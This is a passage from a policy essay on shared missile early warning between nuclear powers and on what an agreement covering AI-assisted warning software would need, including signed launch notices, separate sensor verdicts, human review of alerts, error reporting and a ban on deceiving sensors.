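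The planned joint warning center in Moscow had not opened by June 2001, when, Steinbruner writes, its building stood on an overgrown lot where local teenagers reportedly went to drink. Arms Control Today's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System* reports that a fire that year cut Russia's contact with its warning satellites, for a day by some accounts and four days by others. American data would have been useful to Moscow during the outage if Russian officials had trusted it.

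Cost explains little of the delay. An American admiral did name cost-sharing as an unresolved issue, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold*. But the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that sending filtered American data to Russia would cost about $5 million over five years, compared with $1.34 billion to pay for a full set of new Russian satellites.

Disputes over liability and tax caused the first delay, which continued even after Washington and Moscow settled the same kind of dispute over a more contentious project in autumn 2006. An American official hoped that settlement would set a precedent for the centre, but the following spring two Russian officials tied the centre's fate to the American plan to base ten missile interceptors in Poland. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* reports that this surprised their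 American counterparts.

The Russian officials objected that the centre would reveal sensitive details of their warning system to a country that was putting interceptors nearby. An enemy who knew which areas the system could not see could attack from there, and the interceptors might then stop the few missiles that Russia had left to fire back. Russia's fear was stronger than the ten interceptors justified, but more could be added later.

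Missile defence was not always decisive, though. Clinton and Putin signed the memorandum while deadlocked over the treaty that limited missile defences, and Steinbruner thinks they turned to the centre to get around the impasse. George W. Bush's administration took office in 2001, keener on missile defence and suspicious of projects it had inherited from Clinton. The centre lost its American sponsor before Russia formally set a condition for it.

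Lost trust did the most lasting damage. Russia walked out of the talks in spring 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and returned that autumn only for the Colorado centre. The memorandum's ten-year term was due to end on 4 June 2010 unless the parties extended it. *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010) reports that on 24 June Presidents Obama and Medvedev were still promising to create a way of exchanging launch data. Those talks made little progress, and Alberque and colleagues write that the two sides abandoned them after Russia violated the treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

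### Satellites, aircraft and a global system

Russia proposed a Global Control System that would have extended missile transparency to many countries. According to Alberque and colleagues, Moscow hoped that transparency would dampen American enthusiasm for missile defence. The United States wanted both. The 500 km threshold in the Moscow centre's third phase came from the Russian proposal, and negotiators absorbed the rest into the talks on the Hague Code.

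Under the Russian-American Observation Satellites project, RAMOS, the two countries would have built and operated two satellites that viewed the same missile in infrared from widely separated angles. Scientists first proposed it in 1992, and the Budget Office put the cost of finishing it at $190 million over five years. Forden and colleagues report that the United States cancelled it in March 1999 for reasons that were still unclear a year later. Supporters continued to back the idea for a while, but the satellites were never launched.

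NATO and Russia have exchanged live data on aircraft. From December 2011, their Cooperative Airspace Initiative linked centres in Warsaw and Moscow so that both could follow suspicious aircraft near their borders, mainly to guard against hijackings. A working group organised by the Carnegie Endowment (2012) then proposed a similar arrangement for missiles, in which NATO and Russian officers would pool radar and satellite data in joint centres. The airspace exchange ended in April 2014, when NATO suspended practical cooperation after Russia annexed Crimea. It had lasted less than three years, even though tracks of civilian aircraft reveal few military secrets and both sides wanted to prevent hijackings.

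### What a second system could do about AI errors

Warning software that has gone wrong can be very hard to correct from inside, especially if it combines all of a country's sensors. Shared early warning is attractive as a check on phantom alarms mainly because another country's system has different satellites, engineers and probably software, so it is less likely to fail in the same way at the same moment.

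How much the second system helps depends on who owns it. Suppose an officer has found no launch notice and thinks an attack and a fault equally likely, and the suspected attacker's own feed shows no launch. Assume the feed would correctly show no launch in 99% of faults. If only 5% of attackers could hide their launches from the feed, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to about 5%. If half could, it falls to 34%. If all could, it stays at about 50%, and the feed is no more useful than a denial over the hotline.

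Forden argued in 2001 that Moscow would not rely on information from the United States in times of tension. The data would have passed through American computers first, so a government planning an attack could have edited it. He wanted Washington to help Russia repair its own satellites instead. The Budget Office had already found that the quickest and cheapest help would give Russia the least confidence. Forden's objection is strong when the alarm concerns the country supplying the data, but much weaker when it concerns another country. If Russian software mistook a North Korean test for an attack, the United States would normally have every reason to send accurate data.

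Sharing could also reduce misclassification by improving the forecast of where a real missile will land. Steinbruner explains that computers could use data from a pair of satellites like those planned for RAMOS to estimate the impact point accurately as soon as the engines stopped. A crew would then know that a test was heading for empty ocean several minutes before radars could detect the missile. The Moscow centre could not have provided such a forecast, because its reports would have rounded headings to a whole degree and left out the satellite measurements.

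For a test unlike any that either country has seen before, the other country's assessment may be less useful than it seems, because both countries' classifiers may have learned from similar simulations.

Two countries' software could also count the same evidence twice. For example, Russian software might give a weak signal a score of 0.6 for "attack" and send the score to Beijing. Chinese software might then count it as confirmation of its own weak signal and send back 0.8. Both scores could keep rising without any sensor detecting anything more.

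Extra sensors can add errors even without such a loop. The Budget Office cites research on nuclear accidents which suggests that more warning systems create more ways to fail. If two systems each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 events and a crew reacts to either one, the crew will face about twice as many false alarms as it would with one system. The second system reduces false alarms only if the crew uses it to check the first.

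### Raw data, tracks and verdicts

A state can share its sensor measurements, the tracks its software computed from them, or only its conclusion about whether a launch occurred.

| What the state shares | Use to the other side | Secrets at risk | Room for manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw sensor data** | Can run its own software and look for glints and faults | Sensitivity, coverage and blind spots | Hard to fake consistently, though the sender can cut it off |
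| **Processed tracks** | Can compare position, heading and number with its own sensors | Some, depending on precision | Sender can delete or alter a track |
| **Bare verdict** | Little more than a denial or an admission | Almost none | One false message is enough |

Steinbruner argued that the United States and Russia should simultaneously share radar signals, infrared data and the algorithms that interpret them. He feared that partial sharing might create suspicion instead of reassurance. The Moscow centre's reports would not have included margins of error, so a Russian officer whose radar disagreed with an American report could not have told whether the difference came from rounding or from a second missile.

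His case for sharing the sensor data is good, but sharing the algorithms has a drawback that matters more now than in 2001. If both countries ran the same software on the same data, they would make the same errors. Two independent programs would catch more errors because their results would sometimes differ.

Raw data may also have been filtered before anyone can share them. Forden and colleagues describe how the American warning satellites of the time filtered their measurements in orbit and sent only about half a percent of them to the ground. Signals too faint to cross a preset threshold never reached the ground, so they could not have been shared with Russia. The Russian satellites sent down almost everything, which gave Russia a detailed record of natural backgrounds, such as sunlight on clouds, from which engineers could learn to recognise false signals. Old records like these would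 now be useful for training classifiers, and exchanging them would be less sensitive than exchanging live data.

Secrecy is still a reason not to share raw data. A country that received a sensor's output could compare it with its own launches and work out which ones the sensor missed, even if the output was shared, as Steinbruner thought it could be, without explaining how the sensor worked. The Budget Office warned that such knowledge could help an enemy plan a surprise attack. It also noted that the United States already filtered its data before giving them to allies, which made processed tracks the easiest thing to offer Russia. Tracks look like the best compromise if they include the exact number of missiles and an honest margin of error.

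Even a good feed could fail in a crisis. Steinbruner expected the Moscow centre to be modestly helpful in normal times but possibly dangerous in a confrontation, when Russia would have needed more certainty than the centre could give. He compared it to a nuclear reactor with a known way of failing, which no regulator would license. If the feed stopped, officers who had received data every day for years might take the silence as a sign of attack, even if the other government had only stopped it in protest, as Russia stopped the talks in 1999.

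### A neutral or commercial source

Data from a state outside the dispute would answer Forden's objection better than data from the suspected state. He proposed this himself for China, India and Pakistan, whose joint centres could use information from American and Russian sensors. He wanted to keep an accidental nuclear explosion from starting a war, but the same data could show that a suspected launch had not happened. Few suppliers are neutral, though. The United States, Russia and China own almost all the satellites built to detect missile launches, and each has a stake in most disputes between nuclear-armed states. India might distrust Chinese data about Pakistan for the same reason that Russia distrusted American data about the United States.

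Commercial and civilian satellites are more numerous, and anyone can compare what several of them recorded. They are not designed to detect missile launches, though. Weather satellites sometimes capture a rocket's plume, but those that view a whole hemisphere typically produce a full image only about every ten minutes, which is longer than an ICBM's engines burn. A missile's engines could ignite and burn out between two images, so an image without a plume would be weak evidence that nothing had flown. A private network that watched continuously could do better, although the government that licensed the company might order it to stop supplying data in a crisis. For now, these satellites are more useful for establishing afterwards what happened than for deciding within minutes whether to respond.

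### Golden Dome and the chances of revival

Recent proposals have been more modest than the plans of 2000. In May 2026, Alberque and colleagues counted the Moscow centre among the broad arrangements that fail because states lack shared security interests. They put recommendations on launch notices and crisis communication first, rather than a new centre. The three leaders' Shenzhen dialogue on nuclear risks could still take up shared warning.

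It would meet the old obstacle, US missile defence, on a larger scale. The United States had said that the ten interceptors planned for Poland were meant for Iranian missiles, but Russia did not believe it. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. His order openly covers attacks by "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, which can only mean Russia and China. The two governments jointly condemned the project in May 2025.

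China has more reason to worry about missile defence than Russia did in 2007, because its nuclear force is much smaller and a defence would need to stop fewer missiles. It would be reluctant to show the United States which launches its new warning system can detect. The United States would also have reason to refuse to share data, because Golden Dome depends on satellites that track missiles closely enough for interceptors to hit them. Detailed tracks from those satellites would help an enemy learn how to avoid interception.

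Shared data might also make a missile defence less threatening. In 1992, the first President Bush and Yeltsin agreed to explore a joint defence in which both countries would have received tracking data at the same time. Steinbruner thought such an arrangement would make limits on interceptors easier to negotiate. His argument depends on the United States accepting agreed limits on its defences, and Trump's order set no limits.

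## What would an agreement for AI-enabled warning systems need to contain?

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to share satellite data soon, but they have agreed on a principle about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

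Trump and Xi have since added to it. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said both sides agreed that a human must be involved before any "major military operation", according to AsiaOne. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, and mentions neither nuclear weapons nor warning systems. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of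 military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

Other governments have been more specific, but they have less influence over the forces concerned. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons specifically warned about AI in "early warning systems" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have not agreed to anything as specific. Their best opportunity, the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, ended in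 May without an agreed document.

### Why human control of the launch decision is not enough

Suppose warning software rates a harmless missile test as 97% likely to be an attack. Officers notify the president at minute five, and the president orders retaliation at minute 16. Everyone has kept the 2024 promise that a human would make the decision, but the mistake happened before the president was involved.

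Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the authority to direct the forces, from the hardware and software that make it possible. The Biden-Xi statement concerns the authority, while misclassification happens in the software. Shanahan called the statement an important starting point and hoped that Trump and Xi would turn it into concrete measures.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review came closer to covering warning. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and a missile warning informs that decision. But this was one country's policy, and it did not define what the human had to do. The question has become more pressing since then. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March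 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helped to analyse and interpret large streams of data.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because governments have not agreed on what it means and have no way to hold each other to account. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

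For early warning, those safeguards would have to cover the notices a crew receives, the information on its screens and what the crew does after a mistake. Some possible provisions extend older agreements or published proposals. Others are inferences from past false alarms and from how fusion software works, and no government has publicly proposed them.

### A launch notice that software can read

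A standard launch notice with fixed fields, which the sender must update when plans change, would address two past failures. Norway's letter of December 1994 probably got lost between a ministry and a radar crew, and China's warnings of July 2026 seem to have included a route that its missile did not take. Software could file a standard notice without anyone translating or retyping it. Several agreements already set a 24-hour deadline for notice, and 41 governments asked for one in August. The standard format and the duty to update are inferences from the two failures.

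A notice would also need a digital signature, a code that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. The receiver checks the code with a matching public key. If a hacker changes even one digit of the launch time, the check fails. A signature proves who sent the notice and that nobody has altered it, but not that its contents are true.

Suppose that Washington and Beijing had such an agreement, and that the United States planned to test an ICBM from Vandenberg in California to Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands. The notice might look like this:

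| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Number and version** | 2027-014, version 1 |
| **Launch** | One ICBM |
| **Window** | 12 May 2027, 08:00 to 14:00 GMT |
| **Launch area** | Within 10 km of Vandenberg |
| **Heading** | 260 to 275 degrees |
| **Impact area** | Within 100 km of Kwajalein |
| **Contact** | Duty officer, by text link |
| **Signature** | Code computed from all the fields above |

On 10 May, the test range sends the launch details to an American notification centre, which signs them and transmits them to its counterpart in Beijing. Software there checks the signature and returns a receipt. An officer then forwards the notice to the Chinese warning centre, whose duty officer sends a second receipt. If the second receipt hasn't arrived within six hours, the Americans call. Under this rule, Norway would have learned weeks before its launch that the radar crews had not seen its letter.

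On 11 May, bad weather delays the test by a day. The Americans send version 2 of the notice, with a window on 13 May, and the software in Beijing cancels version 1. Without the update, the Chinese crew would expect a missile on 12 May and have no valid notice for the launch on 13 May.

The missile leaves Vandenberg at 09:12 on 13 May. If the Pentagon's estimates of Chinese capabilities are right, a Chinese satellite detects it within 90 seconds, and an alert reaches a command centre by about 09:16. A program separate from the classifier searches the file and finds that the place, time and number of missiles match version 2. The heading also matches. A missile bound for Kwajalein leaves California almost due west, at about 267 degrees, while one aimed at China would head north-west, at roughly 310 to 340 degrees. The impact point stays provisional until radars can track the missile.

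The program then marks the notice as used, because it covered only one missile. The American centre also sends a message confirming the launch. If a second missile leaves Vandenberg at 09:20, the program finds no matching notice in the file.

Closing notices promptly makes accidental matches much rarer. For a state that tested 50 missiles a year, six-hour windows would be open for at most 300 hours (12.5 days), compared with up to 200 days under the 1988 agreement.

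The receiving state could check most of this with its own satellites, which would reveal an unannounced launch or a wrong launch area. The two centres could also send each other practice notices at random times and measure how long the second receipt took. China would probably object that precise notices help American intelligence, which is its main stated reason for giving little notice now. Every navy would resist naming a submarine's position, so notices of submarine launches would still need to give a large launch area. China would benefit too, because its new warning crews also have to judge American launches.

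### More kinds of missile

Software can match a launch to a notice only if the rules required one. Alberque and colleagues recommend that the Hague Code cover cruise missiles, and that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states use their regular meetings to issue statements on launch notices and to press China to join more formal exchanges. They also suggest a coalition of East Asian states to encourage China to adopt the Code.

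Missile defence tests are a less obvious gap. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required ten days' notice of such tests, including the launch points of the interceptor and the target missile. That duty ended when the United States left the treaty in 2002. Engineers build a target missile to behave like an attacking one, so a classifier that worked well would probably flag it. The Golden Dome programme will need many such tests. Restoring the notice requirement would be a modest step that would not limit missile defence, although the Pentagon might worry that rivals would use the notices to observe its interceptors.

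Warning satellites could check compliance for ballistic missiles and space launches. Cruise missile launches would be much harder to verify, because the missiles fly low and have a far weaker plume. The United States and Russia also use cruise missiles in conventional wars and would insist on exempting combat launches. A rule covering only cruise missile tests would still help India and Pakistan, whose crews have the least time to judge what is coming.

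### Showing what each sensor found

A warning system that combines data from different sensors into a single verdict can hide disagreements between them. Such disagreements exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. An agreement could therefore require each warning centre to display a separate verdict for each type of sensor beside the combined one.

This provision is an inference with some support in existing work. Richter and Tom consider separate algorithms for each type of sensor a sign that a state still applies a two-sensor rule, and in September 2026 the Pentagon requested fusion software that records where its data came from. Under the provision, engineers could still merge raw signals, which can reveal missiles too faint for any single sensor, but they would run the single-sensor classifiers alongside the fused one. They should also train the separate classifiers on different examples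 where possible, or the classifiers will repeat each other's mistakes.

An outsider could not check this by satellite. The states could hold demonstrations in which visitors supply an invented event, such as a bright plume with no radar echo, and check whether the screen shows the disagreement, but the host could still use different software the next day. Chinese engineers who value a fast single answer might object that several verdicts slow officers down. Two extra lines on a display would take a few seconds to read, but if the lines disagreed, an officer might need a minute or more to work out why. The rule is meant to create that delay, which is also its real drawback.

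### Human review before forces change their alert

After the false alarms of June 1980, the United States required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to check direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. An agreement could extend that rule to every party by barring any change of alert based on a software assessment until an officer has checked the output of at least one individual sensor and recorded a reason.

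Kimball has also proposed technical talks on automated "firebreaks", barriers in command systems that stop AI from taking steps that could lead to nuclear escalation. In a warning centre, a simple firebreak would let the software show its output on the officers' screens but give it no connection to the system that sends alert orders. If the officers were slow, this would fail safe because no alert order would go out until they acted.

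An officer who sees only a score of 0.97 can approve or reject it but cannot check it, so the review rule depends on the separate sensor verdicts. Agahi similarly warns against relying on AI-generated assessments in conventional war when nobody has properly verified the intelligence behind them, citing the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people.

Military planners can reasonably object that some alert measures protect forces without bringing them closer to firing. If bombers take off early, an attack can't destroy them on the ground, and their commander feels less pressure to use them. If a submarine's missiles were ten minutes away, a review that delayed takeoff by two minutes could put the bombers at risk and might push leaders towards launching their ICBMs instead. The rule should therefore be strictest for steps towards a launch, such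 as the Soviet preliminary command. For protective steps, a quick check of one sensor would be enough.

Rivals could see some of the results, since satellites can photograph missile trucks leaving their garages and bombers on the runway. But they couldn't tell whether an officer or a program had given the order.

### Reporting warning errors

When one side's forces react to a false alarm, the other side may notice and react in turn. The state that made the mistake could stop this by explaining it. The 1971 American-Soviet agreement already requires each side to report interference with its warning systems, but not errors in its own software. A duty to report those errors would extend this requirement, and the US-Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry the reports if the two governments agreed that it covered military software.

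The agreement would have to define which errors are serious enough to report. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held about 3,850 conferences on odd or possibly threatening readings, but only four incidents led to a Threat Assessment Conference. If Washington had been required to report every odd reading, it would have sent Moscow thousands of messages and given it a detailed list of what confused American sensors. Reporting only the incidents that led to a Threat Assessment Conference would have meant four reports, about one every four or five months.

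A state that had a false warning could tell the other side the same day that the warning was false and that its forces were returning to normal. It could send a fuller account of the cause within, for instance, 30 days. The first message matters most if the other side has seen aircraft take off.

Compliance would be hard to check. Leaks, observed alerts or public audits would reveal some unreported errors, but a false alarm that stayed inside a bunker might remain secret for decades. Moscow has never officially explained what happened in 1995. Embarrassment also gives governments a strong motive to stay silent. India took two days to admit that it had fired a missile into Pakistan.

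The United States has published much more than such a duty would require. In October 1980, Hart and Goldwater described the faults behind that year's false alarms in a public report to the Senate. A description of a failed chip or a badly designed test message reveals little about what the sensors can see. An AI error could be more sensitive, because identifying the harmless launch that confused the software might show an enemy how to confuse it again. A report could give the general cause, such as an unfamiliar trajectory, and leave out the features that misled the classifier.

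### Joint review after incidents

Experts still disagree about how far the Norwegian rocket alarm went, more than 30 years later, partly because the two sides never examined it together. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea offers a model for joint review. Alberque and colleagues trace it to 1968, when a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low past the American aircraft carrier Essex. Formal talks took less than seven months, from October 1971 to May 1972. The agreement requires an annual meeting to review how well it is working and what to improve, and the two countries have expanded its list of prohibited behaviour twice, in 1973 and 1997.

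A yearly meeting of warning officers could do the same for launches. Suppose the American delegation reports that it detected 40 Russian launches and matched 38 of them to notices. The officers would then try to find out why the other two didn't match. Perhaps a clerk mistyped a coordinate in one notice, and the receiving software allowed too little error in heading for the other launch. Crews would also learn what share of its tests the other side announces. They don't have that figure now, and without it they can't judge how suspicious a missing notice is.

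The idea of jointly reviewing warning errors is an inference from the naval agreement. The main weakness of such a review is that Beijing treats military contacts as rewards it can withdraw. Making the review part of the annual US-Chinese talks on crisis communication would at least avoid adding another meeting that Beijing could cancel.

### Reference data from tests

Classifiers make more mistakes on missiles they have no record of. Comparing a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, as Agahi suggests, only works if the missile is already on record, and a new type may not be until it has flown several times.

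Under New START, the United States and Russia shared telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground in flight, on up to five launches a year. The exchange was a transparency measure, but we infer that a similar one could help to train and test warning software.

If all five recognised nuclear-weapon states each released data on five tests a year, engineers would get data on only 25 flights annually. They would need 120 years to collect the roughly 3,000 harmless launches required to show that a classifier was reliable. The exchange could therefore correct particular blind spots but could not prove that the software was safe.

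A simpler exchange might provide much of the benefit. Warning satellites and radars already record other countries' tests, but engineers often lack a reliable label for each recording. The launching state could supply the missile's general class, how long its engines burned and whether the flight went as planned. The receiving state could check some of this against its own recording, which would help guard against a hostile government supplying false data to teach the other side's software to ignore a certain kind of attack.

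Missile designers would be the strongest opponents of sharing data. Data on a missile's plume or on how its warhead moves could help an enemy's interceptors find it, and China and Russia have more reason to fear this now that the United States is building Golden Dome. Data on older missiles and space rockets would be easier to share first, but it would not help much with new missiles, which confuse classifiers most.

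### A ban on deceiving warning sensors

Better notices and displays won't help if someone feeds false data into the system. When New START ended, so did its rule against interfering with the satellites each side used to monitor the other, and the 1971 agreement only requires states to report interference. A new agreement could ban inserting false data into warning networks, blinding warning satellites with lasers, and sending false launch notices.

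The agreement on incidents at sea is again the nearest precedent. Alberque and colleagues describe how Soviet ships used to shine lights and lasers at the bridges of other vessels to blind the crews. The agreement bans simulating attacks on passing ships and shining searchlights at their bridges. Both rules protect a crew's ability to judge whether it is under attack, and applying them to missile warning is an inference.

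The ban would have to exempt decoys carried by missiles, because no nuclear-armed state would give them up. Even then, intelligence agencies would resist it. An agency that breaks into a warning network to read its data can often change the data too, and the victim can't easily tell which it intended. Warning satellites also detect conventional missiles, so a state at war might want to blind them for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

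Verification would depend on the method of deception. A satellite operator would probably notice a laser and could estimate where it came from. A careful hacker might leave no trace, and false data that fooled the software could look like an ordinary error. The ban would therefore work best alongside error reports and joint reviews, which would give each side a reason to investigate odd readings and a place to raise them.

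### Can states agree on software they cannot inspect?

The obvious objection is that nobody can verify software. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but a warning centre could replace its classifier minutes after they left. Letting a rival test the real system would be dangerous, because the rival would learn which launches the system misreads and could imitate them.

The objection is decisive against any provision that limits what a model may be or how accurate it must be. It is much weaker against rules on notices, which satellites can check, and it is not decisive against rules on displays and human review. A state that secretly hid its sensors' disagreements from its own officers would mostly endanger itself, whereas one that hides extra missiles gains a military advantage over a rival that keeps the rules. A state might still hide the disagreements for speed, but the temptation to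 cheat is smaller. States could also exchange test examples, such as recordings of unusual but harmless launches, and let each side run them at home and keep the results private. Both systems might improve without either state learning anything about the other's software.

Transparency is a more serious problem, and how serious depends on the provision. A launch notice reveals little beyond what public warnings to pilots and ships already do. An error report reveals somewhat more, and data on a sensor's performance could show an enemy where to attack. Putting all of these into one agreement would let objections to the most sensitive provision block the others.

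A third objection is that AI changes too quickly for treaties, which can take years to negotiate. Perry World House (2026) lists this as an obstacle, along with states' wish to stay flexible while a technology is new and the involvement of private companies, but considers all three often overstated. It argues that the relevant pace is how fast militaries can absorb AI, which is slow enough for an agreement reached now to cover capabilities that will be in flux for years, not months. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies' standards and testing methods are already partly public and an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

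The reply that militaries absorb new technology slowly is persuasive for nuclear forces, which replace their equipment over decades, but less so for data-processing software. Strategic Command already calls AI integral to its work, and the Pentagon's September request sought commercial technology that could respond within five seconds. A warning centre could adopt several generations of models before diplomats finished a treaty.

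It would be better to write rules that don't depend on the model. Requirements to show the radar's result separately and to have an officer check it apply equally to a neural network of 2026 and to whatever replaces it. A rule that named a type of network or capped the number of parameters would soon be out of date. The annual review could handle details such as tolerances and message formats, much as the naval agreement has changed without a new treaty.

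The harder obstacle may be that states want to keep their options open. They will know better what to agree on once they have used AI in warning for some years, but by then they will have built systems and procedures around it. For example, it is much easier to give each sensor a separate line on a warning display while engineers are still designing it.

### What one state can do, and what needs a new agreement

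A government can adopt several provisions alone to protect itself from its own mistakes, as the United States did when it changed its procedures after 1980. Others work only if both sides take part.

| Provision | One state alone | Through existing arrangements | Where a new agreement is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed, updated notices** | Can send them now | 1988 and 2009 agreements, Hague Code | United States and China; India and China |
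| **Wider missile coverage** | Can announce extra tests | Hague Code, India-Pakistan agreement | Binding rules for cruise missiles and missile defence tests |
| **Separate sensor verdicts** | Can adopt fully | None | Only for assurance that others do the same |
| **Human review of alerts** | Can adopt fully | Could give detail to the 2024 Biden-Xi statement | Shared definition of a change of alert |
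| **Reports of warning errors** | Can volunteer them | 1971 agreement, AI incident channel | A binding threshold and deadline |
| **Joint review** | Not possible | Annual US-Chinese crisis talks | Other pairs of states, or all five powers |
| **Reference data** | Can release data on old missiles | None since New START expired | Regular exchange on new missiles |
| **Ban on deceiving sensors** | Can make a pledge | 1971 agreement covers reporting only | Any mutual ban |

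Similar additions could be made to agreements related to the 1971 one. Alberque and colleagues list agreements on nuclear accidents between France and the Soviet Union (1976), Britain and the Soviet Union (1977), and India and Pakistan (2007). The French and British agreements do not require the parties to announce launches. China is not a party to any of the four agreements, so the AI channel and the planned military memorandum are more likely starting points for Beijing.

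A political commitment would be quicker than a treaty, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. Perry World House warns that polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could block a treaty or prevent its implementation. Kimball prefers a binding agreement. That makes most sense for the ban on deception, because a state gives up something it might want to use, and for deadlines, because governments tend to miss them when they aren't binding. Human review and separate verdicts could begin as published national rules.

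Keeping the launch notice separate from the other provisions would be wise, because SALT II's notification rule failed along with the treaty, while the separate 1988 agreement has outlasted two arms treaties. A US-Chinese notice agreement could come first, followed by error reports and reviews if it worked.

The two governments could start on an agreement through the action plan for what they call strategic stability, which they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
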